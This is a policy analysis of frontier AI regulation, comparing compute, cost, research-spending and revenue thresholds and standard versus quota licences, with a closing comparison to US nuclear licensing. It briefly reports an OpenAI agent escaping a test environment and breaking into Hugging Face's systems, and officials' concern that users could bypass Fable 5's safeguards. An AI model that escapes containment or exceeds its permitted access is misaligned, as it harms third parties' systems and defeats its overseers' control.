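Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes Illinois SB 315 as the third law in what looks like a coordinated set. SB 315 reserves some duties for "large frontier developers." The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the states' definitions of that term as similar, so the Illinois revenue threshold is probably close to California's.

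The federal FRONTIER Act would use both revenue and spending in its thresholds. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes two tiers of duties beyond the basic ones for all frontier developers. "Large" developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to certify that they follow it. "Very large" developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework is adequate.

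| Law or proposal | Sum of money | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | $100 million | Compute cost of training a model |
| RAISE Act before amendment (2025) | $100 million | Training cost |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) | Over $1 billion | Research spending in a year |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over $500 million | Revenue in the previous year |
| RAISE Act as amended | Over $500 million | Yearly revenue |
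| FRONTIER Act, large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Revenue and development spending over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Revenue and development spending over three years |

Except in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, each dollar threshold applies alongside a compute threshold. A developer must meet both to be covered, so adding the dollar threshold can only reduce the number of covered developers. SB 53's revenue threshold therefore exempts some developers from the heavier duties, but it can't bring in a developer with no model above 10^26 FLOP.

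### How a training-cost line ages

At 2025 prices, with an H100 chip renting for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If compute per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, the same sum buys 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP three years later. A threshold set in dollars of training cost therefore rises automatically when measured in FLOP, which answers the critics of SB 1047 who worried about cheaper compute. The threshold does not adjust for larger training budgets or better algorithms.

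The following table starts with Grok 4's training run, the largest known in 2025, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and assumes the compute used in the largest run quadruples each year. The last two columns show what a developer could build for $100 million, measured by the compute the same model would have needed at the start.

| Years | FLOP that $100 million buys | Largest run in FLOP | Largest run ÷ $100 million run | Equivalent with threefold algorithmic gains | Equivalent with sixfold gains |
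|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 7 | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 9.7 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 21 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 61 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 181 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^28 |

The largest training run will be 64 times larger in three years if it grows fourfold a year, or 125 times larger if it grows fivefold. Over that time, a $100 million threshold would fall from about a seventh of the largest run's cost to less than a hundredth. To stay at a seventh, the threshold would have to rise to $2.6 billion with fourfold growth or $5.1 billion with fivefold growth.

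A fixed cost threshold thus keeps the number of covered developers slightly lower than a fixed compute threshold does, but it is worse at covering dangerous models. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer training just under 10^26 FLOP could after three years match a model that would originally have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Under the cost threshold, the developer could match a model that would have taken 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP, because hardware also gets cheaper. A government that used $100 million as a ceiling on unlicensed training would have to lower it even faster than a ceiling in FLOP.

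SB 1047's $100 million cost condition would have made little difference to the number of covered models. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million, so at first every model above the compute threshold would have met the cost condition. After about 13 months of hardware progress, a run of that size would have cost less than $100 million. By the third year, the condition would have exempted models between 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about four new models a year in that range, out of some 34 above 10^26 in 2028.

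Chip prices also don't fall steadily. H100 rental prices rose between January and August 2026, raising the cost of a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP from $83 million to about $125 million. That increase would have moved the run from below the cost threshold to above it.

A statute also has to specify whose costs count. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high as those based on the depreciation of purchased hardware. A developer that owns its chips could therefore report $50 million for a run that would cost $100 million on rented chips.

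A notable model can cost far less to train than the $100 million threshold. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost about $6 million, including the cost of training its base model, V3.

### Counting a company's research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose replacing model-by-model coverage with what they call entity-based regulation, which applies to a business and its activities, as much of American banking and insurance law does. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research aimed at broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an example, and they say legislators could count only compute spending or combine it with other conditions.

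Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. A law that regulated OpenAI as a company could cover o1-mini regardless of its training compute. It could also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems, a foreign government stealing a training method, or hundreds of small models working together.

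Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that compute will remain easy to count. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes training compute as relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. They reply with cases where the count is unclear. A run may fail and restart from a saved copy, or a model may produce the data used to train another. Some future models may keep learning after release, so running them would also train them. States could resolve these cases differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another.

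The same objection applies to training cost, which is the number of operations multiplied by a price. Anyone calculating it has to settle every dispute about which operations count and then choose the price. Total research spending avoids most of these disputes because it includes failed runs, synthetic data and experiments.

A threshold on research spending creates an accounting problem because a developer may use the same chips for research and for serving customers, and only its internal records show how much goes to each. This is partly why Epoch AI's estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta have wide ranges. A company near a $1 billion threshold could describe some of its research as product support or divide the spending among subsidiaries.

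Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to see through such arrangements, because banking and labour law already have tests for treating commonly controlled companies as one, and because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. This argument is convincing for OpenAI, whose planned compute spending for 2026 is fifty times the proposed threshold, but less so for developers close to the threshold, who attract less attention and have more to gain from a small change in their accounts.

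They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, since the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. The evidence supports the claim about companies but not the one about budgets. The five leaders that Epoch AI tracks in 2026 were also ahead in mid-2025. But Anthropic spent over twenty times as much on computing in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. Even allowing for the share that served customers, a threshold that Anthropic might have been below in 2023 is now a small part of a leading company's budget.

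A fixed threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would cover more developers each year, starting with well-funded newcomers. Ineffable Intelligence would qualify if it spent nearly all of its $1.1 billion in funding on research in one year. Whether this is a flaw depends on the law's purpose. The list of covered developers would grow, but a newcomer with that much money is a plausible source of additional risk.

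Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge the more serious weakness. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, a law limited to the biggest spenders would miss many of the developers building them. They still think such a law would be necessary for the leading developers, but say they have no very good answer for the rest.

### Hard cases for a revenue line

A revenue test fails most clearly when a well-funded laboratory has nothing to sell. Reflection AI has raised $2.13 billion, enough for several runs of 10^26 FLOP even at the high chip prices of 2026. If it trained a model on that scale with revenue below $500 million, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending condition. King points out that a research company with no revenue could spend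 well over $10 billion without becoming "very large".

King would make either condition sufficient. This would bring in the laboratory without revenue, but it would also put some companies that have little to do with frontier AI in the top tier. A bank or retailer with more than $5 billion in revenue would need only one model above 10^26 FLOP to be treated like OpenAI. Adding a modest spending minimum to the either-or rule would avoid most such cases.

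SB 53 already treats large companies this way at its lower threshold, since it counts gross revenue from all kinds of business. Aramco's largest listed model used less than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law doesn't apply to the company. But if hardware improved as assumed above, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $56 million after three years. An oil company that paid for one would be a large frontier developer even if its model were far behind the frontier, while a specialist laboratory with a much stronger model but little revenue would not. New York exempts accredited universities when they do academic research, but California has no such exemption.

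Revenue is a better indicator of some risks than of others. A company with high AI revenue probably has many users, and a fault in its model could affect them all at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with the systemic risk posed by a large bank. Revenue is a much weaker indicator of whether a developer might lose control of a model during internal testing, or whether one user could get help with a weapon. A developer that gives away its model's weights may have low revenue because other people can run the model without paying.

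A foreign developer's revenue can be hard to establish. MiniMax and Z.ai publish figures because their shares trade on a stock exchange, but a private company does not have to publish its accounts. To apply the heavier duties, a state official would have to prove that the company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and earned more than $500 million, with much of the evidence abroad. New York's law also requires some connection with the state, such as operating the model there. Gluck notes that New York will publish the names of large frontier developers that file the required statement, but the list will depend on companies filing it.

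Another problem is that SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so its threshold lags behind fast growth. Suppose a developer's annualized revenue (its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) grows at a constant percentage rate from $100 million in January to $1 billion in December. It passes $500 million in September, but revenue for the whole year is only about $390 million, so the developer stays below the $500 million threshold throughout the following year. If annualized revenue rises tenfold again that year, the developer becomes "large" about 16 months after passing $500 million in annualized revenue, when its annualized revenue is $10 billion.

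Anthropic has grown faster than this for at least a short period. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, Anthropic took in about $4.4 billion that quarter, nearly nine times California's annual revenue threshold. Anthropic had almost certainly passed the threshold in 2025, so the delay didn't affect its status when SB 53 took effect, but it would matter for the next company to grow this fast. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute avoids most of the delay by including planned spending, but a similar clause for revenue would depend on sales forecasts, which are much less reliable than budgets.

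SB 53 adds the revenues of affiliates, so Google can't escape the heavier duties by putting its AI research in a separate company with no customers. A small laboratory could also become "large" on the day a big company buys it. The law is less clear about investments. A start-up controlled by a wealthy parent probably counts as its affiliate, but a minority investment, such as Nvidia's in Mistral, probably doesn't make the two companies affiliates. A laboratory could therefore take billions of dollars from companies far above the revenue threshold and remain below it.

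### Checking and avoiding each test

The table compares the four tests as if each were used alone. The last two columns show which developers a dollar-cost or revenue test would add or remove compared with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Test | How easy it is to check | How a developer could avoid it | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Hard from outside, but a cloud provider can measure use | Train more efficiently | – | – |
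| $100 million for a training run | Harder, since it needs the operations and a price | Train more efficiently, choose a favourable price, or move costs into experiments | Developers of somewhat smaller models when chips are expensive | Developers of models just above 10^26 when chips are cheap |
| $1 billion a year on research | Needs access to internal accounts | Reclassify research or divide it among companies | Big spenders whose models are all below 10^26 | Developers that reach 10^26 on a smaller budget |
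| $500 million in yearly revenue | Easy for listed companies, hard for private foreign ones | Delay selling, or give models away | Every large company, whatever its business | Laboratories funded by investors or governments |

Revenue's one practical advantage over the other tests is that a developer knows last year's figure before it begins a training run, and the public knows it too if the company publishes its accounts. That makes revenue a convenient way to decide which developers can afford the paperwork. But it is the weakest of the four tests for identifying who can build a dangerous system, because it measures commercial success after the model exists.

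Research spending tracks a company's ability to build a frontier AI system more closely than revenue does. A spending threshold would cover a wealthy laboratory before its first product, as well as models a company uses only internally. However, regulators would need the company's own records to measure its spending, whereas chip suppliers and cloud providers also have records that indicate its compute use.

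### Why exempt developers can still train

None of the three state laws makes revenue a condition for training a model. A frontier developer in California with revenue below $500 million must still publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report serious incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it may not punish employees who raise safety concerns.

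A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments or send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use of its models. It can still buy chips and begin another training run. It doesn't need $500 million in revenue to pay for a $139 million run, because investors can cover the whole cost.

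Suppose twelve developers have models above 10^26 FLOP and five of them have revenue above the threshold. If each developer carries the illustrative 2% risk, the combined risk is 9.6% for those five and 21.5% for all twelve. The seven exempt developers alone have a combined risk of 13.2%. Raising the revenue threshold until it covered only three developers would leave the total risk at 21.5%.

These exemptions do less harm in a law whose main purpose is to gather information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point. A state can learn a good deal from the largest companies even if it hears less from the others. But a law with these exemptions cannot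 limit the number of frontier developers, because it exempts most of the companies that might become one.

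## Licences that set a standard and licences that limit numbers

Companies below the revenue thresholds can still begin large training runs because they don't need anyone's permission. Under a licensing system, they would need permission first, and the licensing authority could refuse an application or withdraw a licence later. A company covered by a threshold can act first, but then owes the government reports or tests.

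Everyone who passes the driving test can get a driving licence, which makes it a standard licence, whereas a New York taxi medallion is a quota licence because the city limits how many exist. If twelve AI companies met the requirements, all twelve would get a standard licence, but a quota of four would exclude eight even if they were just as safe as the rest.

Only a quota guarantees a small number of licensed developers, but it also forces the authority to choose among qualified applicants. An auction would select the richest applicants and a first-come rule would select the earliest, and neither group may be the most careful. Since one careless developer can add more risk than three careful ones, a quota could lose much of its benefit under a poor selection method.

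### When a standard licence keeps the number down

A standard licence reduces the number of developers only if complying with it is very expensive or very difficult.

The effect of expense follows from the earlier limit on how many developers a market can support, M ÷ F, or customers' yearly payments above running costs divided by each developer's yearly spending on new models. If a licence adds a yearly compliance cost L, the limit becomes

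M ÷ (F + L)

Suppose M is $12 billion and F is $1 billion, so the market can support 12 developers. For a licence to reduce that to four, compliance would have to cost each developer $2 billion a year, twice as much as developing the models.

Even a cost that high would soon stop mattering if the market grew quickly. The next table assumes that each year M triples and F grows 2.4-fold, while compliance still costs $2 billion.

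| Years | Developers with no licence | With a standard licence | With a quota of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 23 | 20 | 4 |

Compliance would have to cost about $67 billion a year to hold the number of developers at four in the third year. If M only doubled each year, the market would support six developers by the third year with or without the licence, because rising development costs alone would limit the number. The formula also assumes that developers need to make a profit, so it applies poorly to a government laboratory or one with a very rich owner.

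A difficult licensing test may not keep the number of licensed developers small for long. If twelve companies apply and each has a one-in-three chance of passing, four will pass the first round on average. If the others can reapply with the same chance, the expected total is about seven after two rounds and eight after three. The total would probably rise faster, because applicants would learn what the regulator wants and copy the methods that passed.

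At the extreme, a regulator could demand something nobody knows how to provide, such as proof that a model can never escape its developer's control. The licence would then act as a moratorium until someone found a way to prove this. After that, the number of licensed developers would depend on how quickly the method spread.

### Company, training run, release or data centre

A licence can apply to different things, and what it applies to determines when an authority can refuse permission and what the holder may do without asking again.

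| Licence for | When the authority can refuse | What can still multiply |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Before it starts frontier work | Its training runs, internal uses and releases |
| A training run | Before each large run | Uses of the finished model, and runs too small to need a licence |
| A release | After training | Training runs and internal uses |
| A data centre | Before it opens or expands | Developers and runs that share the site |

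A company licence doesn't limit how many models each company trains, so it doesn't support the premise that the few developers above the threshold don't multiply their own attempts. Suppose a quota holds the field to four companies, and each trains large models at OpenAI's earlier pace of about three and a half a year, for a total of 14 runs. At the illustrative 2% risk per run, the combined risk in a single year is 24.6%, about three times the 7.8% it would be if each company trained one model.

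A quota on training runs deals with this directly. If the authority issued four permits a year, the combined risk would be 7.8% whether four companies used one each or one company used all four. Companies would then have a reason to make each permitted run as large as possible, which could raise the risk per run. The authority would also have to decide when a restarted or extended run counts as a new one, a dispute about counting compute that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise.

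A release licence comes too late to prevent some of the most serious accidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The agent used two OpenAI models, including an internal prototype that the company was still evaluating. A regulator that licensed only releases would have had no chance to refuse the prototype a licence before the break-in.

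Licensing data centres has the advantage that inspectors can find large sites, including those of companies that never apply for a licence. But a site with a million H100s could complete more than 100 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and the operator might rent it to several developers. A data-centre licence therefore limits the number of attempts to train frontier models only if its conditions also cover how the site is used.

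### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing frontier AI became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate. He called for an agency that would license the development of large models and set tests for them to pass before release, as The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* recounts. The agency could also revoke licences. The same month, Microsoft published a blueprint that called for licences to operate the most powerful models and for AI systems that control critical infrastructure to run only in licensed data centres.

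Both companies proposed licences that set a standard, since neither proposed a maximum number of licences. Altman's licence would apply before training, so it could stop a developer from trying to build a model, while a licence to operate a model might apply only after the model had been built.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework under which companies would hold the licences. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit applicants.

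A well-funded company can meet the conditions in the framework, and the framework's scope would have grown quickly. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 in user rankings, and all of them could have needed a licence, in addition to makers of facial recognition software. Some of the 16 were foreign and might not have needed an American licence, but a standard fixed at GPT-4's level clearly would not have kept the group small.

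*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, was more cautious about licensing. It listed licences for frontier models as one way to make developers follow safety standards, alongside giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers. Both options aim at compliance, so this too would be a licence that sets a standard.

At least one proposal from that year would set a true quota of one developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international institution with exclusive authority to develop advanced AI, with member states enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. This would keep the number of lawful developers at one for as long as governments enforced it. The institution would still decide how many attempts to make. The better argument for the proposal is that an institution without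 rivals might take more care over each run.

### The federal bills of 2025 and 2026

American politics then moved away from licensing for a time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's public support for licensing in 2023 with the federal government's later opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in 2025, but proposed mandatory government testing of models before release instead of licences for companies. Biometric Update reported that their bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and give the Department of Energy 90 days to start the testing programme. The tests would estimate the chance of incidents such as loss of control or use of a model as a weapon.

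Under the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations that judge AI companies' safety practices, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers themselves would need no permission to begin development. The bill defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The commerce secretary could later suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk."

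Requiring developers to use licensed assessors could unintentionally limit the number of developers. If there were five licensed assessors and each could handle two of the largest developers, an eleventh developer would have to wait or break the law. The shortage would ease as more assessors qualified, so it could delay new developers but probably wouldn't keep them out for long.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that included a power of this kind by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

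The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, is the clearest example of a licence. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime. Because each new model would need its own approval, the Act would limit releases more tightly than a licence granted to a company could. It would not limit how many developers could train models and apply for approval.

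Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or the inputs it uses to develop frontier models. If the Center used that power to limit training compute per company, it could reduce the number of large training runs without reducing the number of companies.

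Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall to about a fifth during those 18 months.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written its rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they would need a permit to work on advanced AI at all, with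 a threshold that the department's secretary could adjust. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives some support to Wilkins's broader reading, because it says the review process should make both development and deployment safe.

If the bill requires approval only for deployment, companies could resume training once the pause ended, and the number of capable developers could grow. If it requires a permit for development, the department could refuse a newcomer before its first training run. In either case, the pause works as a temporary quota of zero, and a standard then replaces it.

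| Proposal | What needs permission | Type of licence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | Developing large models | Standard |
| Microsoft's blueprint (2023) | Operating the most powerful models, and some data centres | Standard |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Companies developing advanced or high-risk models | Standard |
| MAGIC (2023) | Developing advanced AI | Quota of one |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Nothing by licence, but tests come before release | None |
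| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Assessing AI companies | Standard, for assessors only |
| Sanders-Casar bill (2026) | Advanced AI, after a pause | Quota of zero, then standard |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Each release | Standard |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | Internal and external deployment | Standard, with possible limits on inputs |

None of the federal bills sets a positive number of developers. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, none of the proposals to mandate audits, tests or shutdown powers had been adopted by late November 2026. Their prospects may improve in 2027 because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterms, but President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry.

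In July, Bloomberg reported that administration officials were considering an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. That authority admits any firm that meets its rules, so a close copy for AI would also set a standard without limiting the number of licences.

EU law has no general licence to train AI models either. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can later require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

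### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The United States came closest to withdrawing a developer's permission through export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees in the United States.

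Officials were reportedly worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. According to Mondaq, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Formally, the department imposed a licence requirement on models that had not needed one before. The effect was like withdrawing permission, because Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and had to take it down.

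The U.S. lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later a third letter told the company that a licence was "no longer required" for either family of models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

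The department often uses private letters of this kind. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they typically require a licence for dealings with particular buyers, such as Chinese companies that want chipmaking equipment. A requirement that covered every foreign person had no precedent.

The order's legal basis is also open to challenge. The department treated remote use of a model as an export, but in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

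Officials decided this case at their discretion. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the department set no limit on the number of permitted developers. In August, five senators complained in a letter that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

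Officials could use this kind of discretion to keep the number of developers small, but they could also reverse a decision within weeks, as they did here. The June order restricted access to models, and its reported terms did not limit new training runs. It may have slowed Anthropic's research while foreign staff couldn't use the company's best models. But Anthropic kept the models and the ability to build more, so the number of capable developers stayed the same.

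### China's filing requirement as a test

Since 2023, China has run something close to a licence that sets a standard for generative AI services, and it publishes the filing totals. Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but providers must complete it with the authorities to lawfully offer a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the same test in China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which require providers who meet it to file the algorithm and carry out a safety assessment.

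China's regulator added 446 generative AI services to its national list in 2025, raising the total from 302 to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports another 48 for January and February 2026, and a later entry reports 72 for March and April.

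| Date | Services on the national list | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | – |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 48 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 72 |

The last two totals are the 2025 figure plus the new filings. Services joined the list at about 37 a month in 2025 and 30 a month in early 2026, so growth slowed a little but showed no sign of reaching a limit.

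The totals count services, and one company may file several, so there are fewer companies than filings. They also leave out applicants who failed or gave up. Even so, a compulsory standard that admits hundreds of services a year is clearly not a cap. Most of those services are far from the frontier, and there are far fewer leading Chinese developers, with only six among those that Epoch AI studies. Money and chips explain that difference better than the filing rule does, because the rule applies to both groups.

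In China, one approved model can support many applications, which are listed separately. A company that builds a product on a model already on the national list can register it with a local regulator instead of making its own national filing. Local regulators had registered 435 such products by the end of 2025, 330 of them during that year, and the total reached 530 by the end of April 2026.

The filing rule is weaker evidence about licences for frontier training. It depends on public influence, so a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally may have nothing to file. A licence with much harder safety tests might also admit far fewer applicants. China's experience therefore doesn't rule out that a licence that sets a standard could keep the number of frontier developers small, but its requirements would have to be too hard for most serious applicants, and the regulator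 would have to raise them as applicants improved.

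## What licensing did to the number of firms in nuclear power, banking and pharmaceuticals

China's filing rule is only a few years old, but nuclear power, banking and pharmaceuticals have been licensed for decades. In the United States, each of these industries has at some point lost many of its firms or almost stopped gaining new ones while licensing was in force. Mergers, rising costs and falling demand also reduce the number of firms, so licensing is only one possible cause.

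### Nuclear power: who runs the reactors

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. Each licence covers one reactor at one site, lasts 40 years, and can be renewed for up to 20 years at a time. It is a standard licence because the law sets no maximum number of reactors or operators.

For about four decades, regulated utilities owned all US power reactors, and most utilities had only one or two. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the 103 reactors to independent power producers, and the three largest companies came to control a third of nuclear capacity (Davis and Wolfram, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, 2012).

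A 2011 draft of the study by Davis and Wolfram makes it possible to estimate how far the number of operators fell. For each reactor, it counts how many others the same company ran. The average was below three before the sales and above six by 2009. If the average reactor's operator runs m others, the industry is as concentrated as one with

103 ÷ (m + 1)

operators of equal size. That gives more than 25 before the sales and fewer than 15 in 2009.

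| Date | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | Operators, if all were the same size | More than 25 |
| 2009 | Operators, if all were the same size | Fewer than 15 |
| Early 2025 | Parent companies, large and small | 21 |

The last row comes from the NRC and includes companies with a single reactor, so it doesn't show that the industry has become less concentrated since 2009.

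Most of the change happened quickly. At the end of 1999, the three largest owners together had 20,650 megawatts of capacity, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By November 2001, the three largest had 30,022 megawatts, mainly because Entergy had bought several plants and two of the leading owners had merged to form Exelon.

Licensing is unlikely to have caused the consolidation, because the requirement had existed since the 1950s and dozens of utilities had operated under it. The NRC (2001) attributed the consolidation to economic deregulation. Under the old price rules, a utility earned a return on its reactor regardless of how well the reactor ran. In a competitive market, an hour's outage at a typical two-reactor plant cost the owner about $120,000 in lost sales, so companies that were good at avoiding outages had a reason to buy reactors from companies that were not.

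If anything, the need for official approval slowed the mergers. The NRC has to approve every transfer of a reactor licence, and state officials can also object to a sale. State regulators vetoed the sale of the Vermont Yankee plant in 2000, and New Jersey rejected a merger between Exelon and another large owner, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Power Plant Purchases, Mergers and Management Rationalisation*. Thomas (2000) reported a consultant's prediction that five or six companies would end up owning all the country's plants (*Further consolidation forecast for nuclear industry*). A quarter of a century later, about four times that many companies still own them.

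The sale prices also suggest that a reactor's price depended mostly on what it could earn, and that licences were not scarce in the way taxi medallions are. In 1999 and 2000, companies bought four licensed plants for between $16 and $29 per kilowatt of capacity, a tiny fraction of the cost of building one. In 2002, a buyer paid $731 per kilowatt for the Seabrook plant under the same licensing system. The comparison is rough because buyers also took on the cost of eventually dismantling the plants.

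### Whether fewer operators made reactors safer

In a draft paper, Davis and Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in reactors' operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter. They compared reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales. They also compared companies with different numbers of reactors and concluded that consolidation explained very little of the improvement. Most of it apparently came from the new owners' stronger incentive to keep reactors running.

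The draft's only measure of safety is the number of automatic emergency shutdowns. These became less frequent at the reactors that changed hands, but the fall was not statistically significant. The results rule out an increase of more than about 5%. Emergency shutdowns are a poor measure of the chance of a severe accident, as Davis and Wolfram acknowledge, so the study provides little evidence on whether a few large operators are safer than many small ones.

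Consolidation also left the number of reactors almost unchanged. The EIA's *U.S. nuclear industry*, a government overview, lists 94 operating reactors in March 2026, compared with 103 around the time of the sales. If each reactor has its own chance of an accident, transferring reactors to fewer companies reduces the total risk only when those companies run them more safely. The same would be true if a few AI companies took over their rivals' training projects and continued them all.

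### Nuclear power: why so few companies build

Licensing could have had a larger effect on how many companies build reactors. By 2003 American utilities had ordered 259 reactors and cancelled 124, and they had placed no new orders since 1978. The decline began before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 led to stricter rules. From 1975 to 1978, utilities cancelled 37 orders and placed 13 new ones.

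In 2007 companies began to apply again, this time for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The NRC accepted 18 applications for review, covering 28 large reactors.

| Stage reached | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Application accepted for review | 28 |
| Licence issued | 14 |
| Licence still in force in early 2025 | 8 |
| In operation | 2 |

Eight of the 18 applications led to licences. The other ten ended when the applicants asked the NRC to suspend or cancel its review. The NRC's summary lists no refusals on safety grounds, and the holders of the six licences no longer in force gave them up. The two operating reactors are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and the second opened in April 2024.

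UniStar, which had applied to build a reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, became wholly owned by the French company EDF in 2010. American law doesn't allow a foreign company to control a reactor, so UniStar could not go ahead unless it found a majority owner in the United States.

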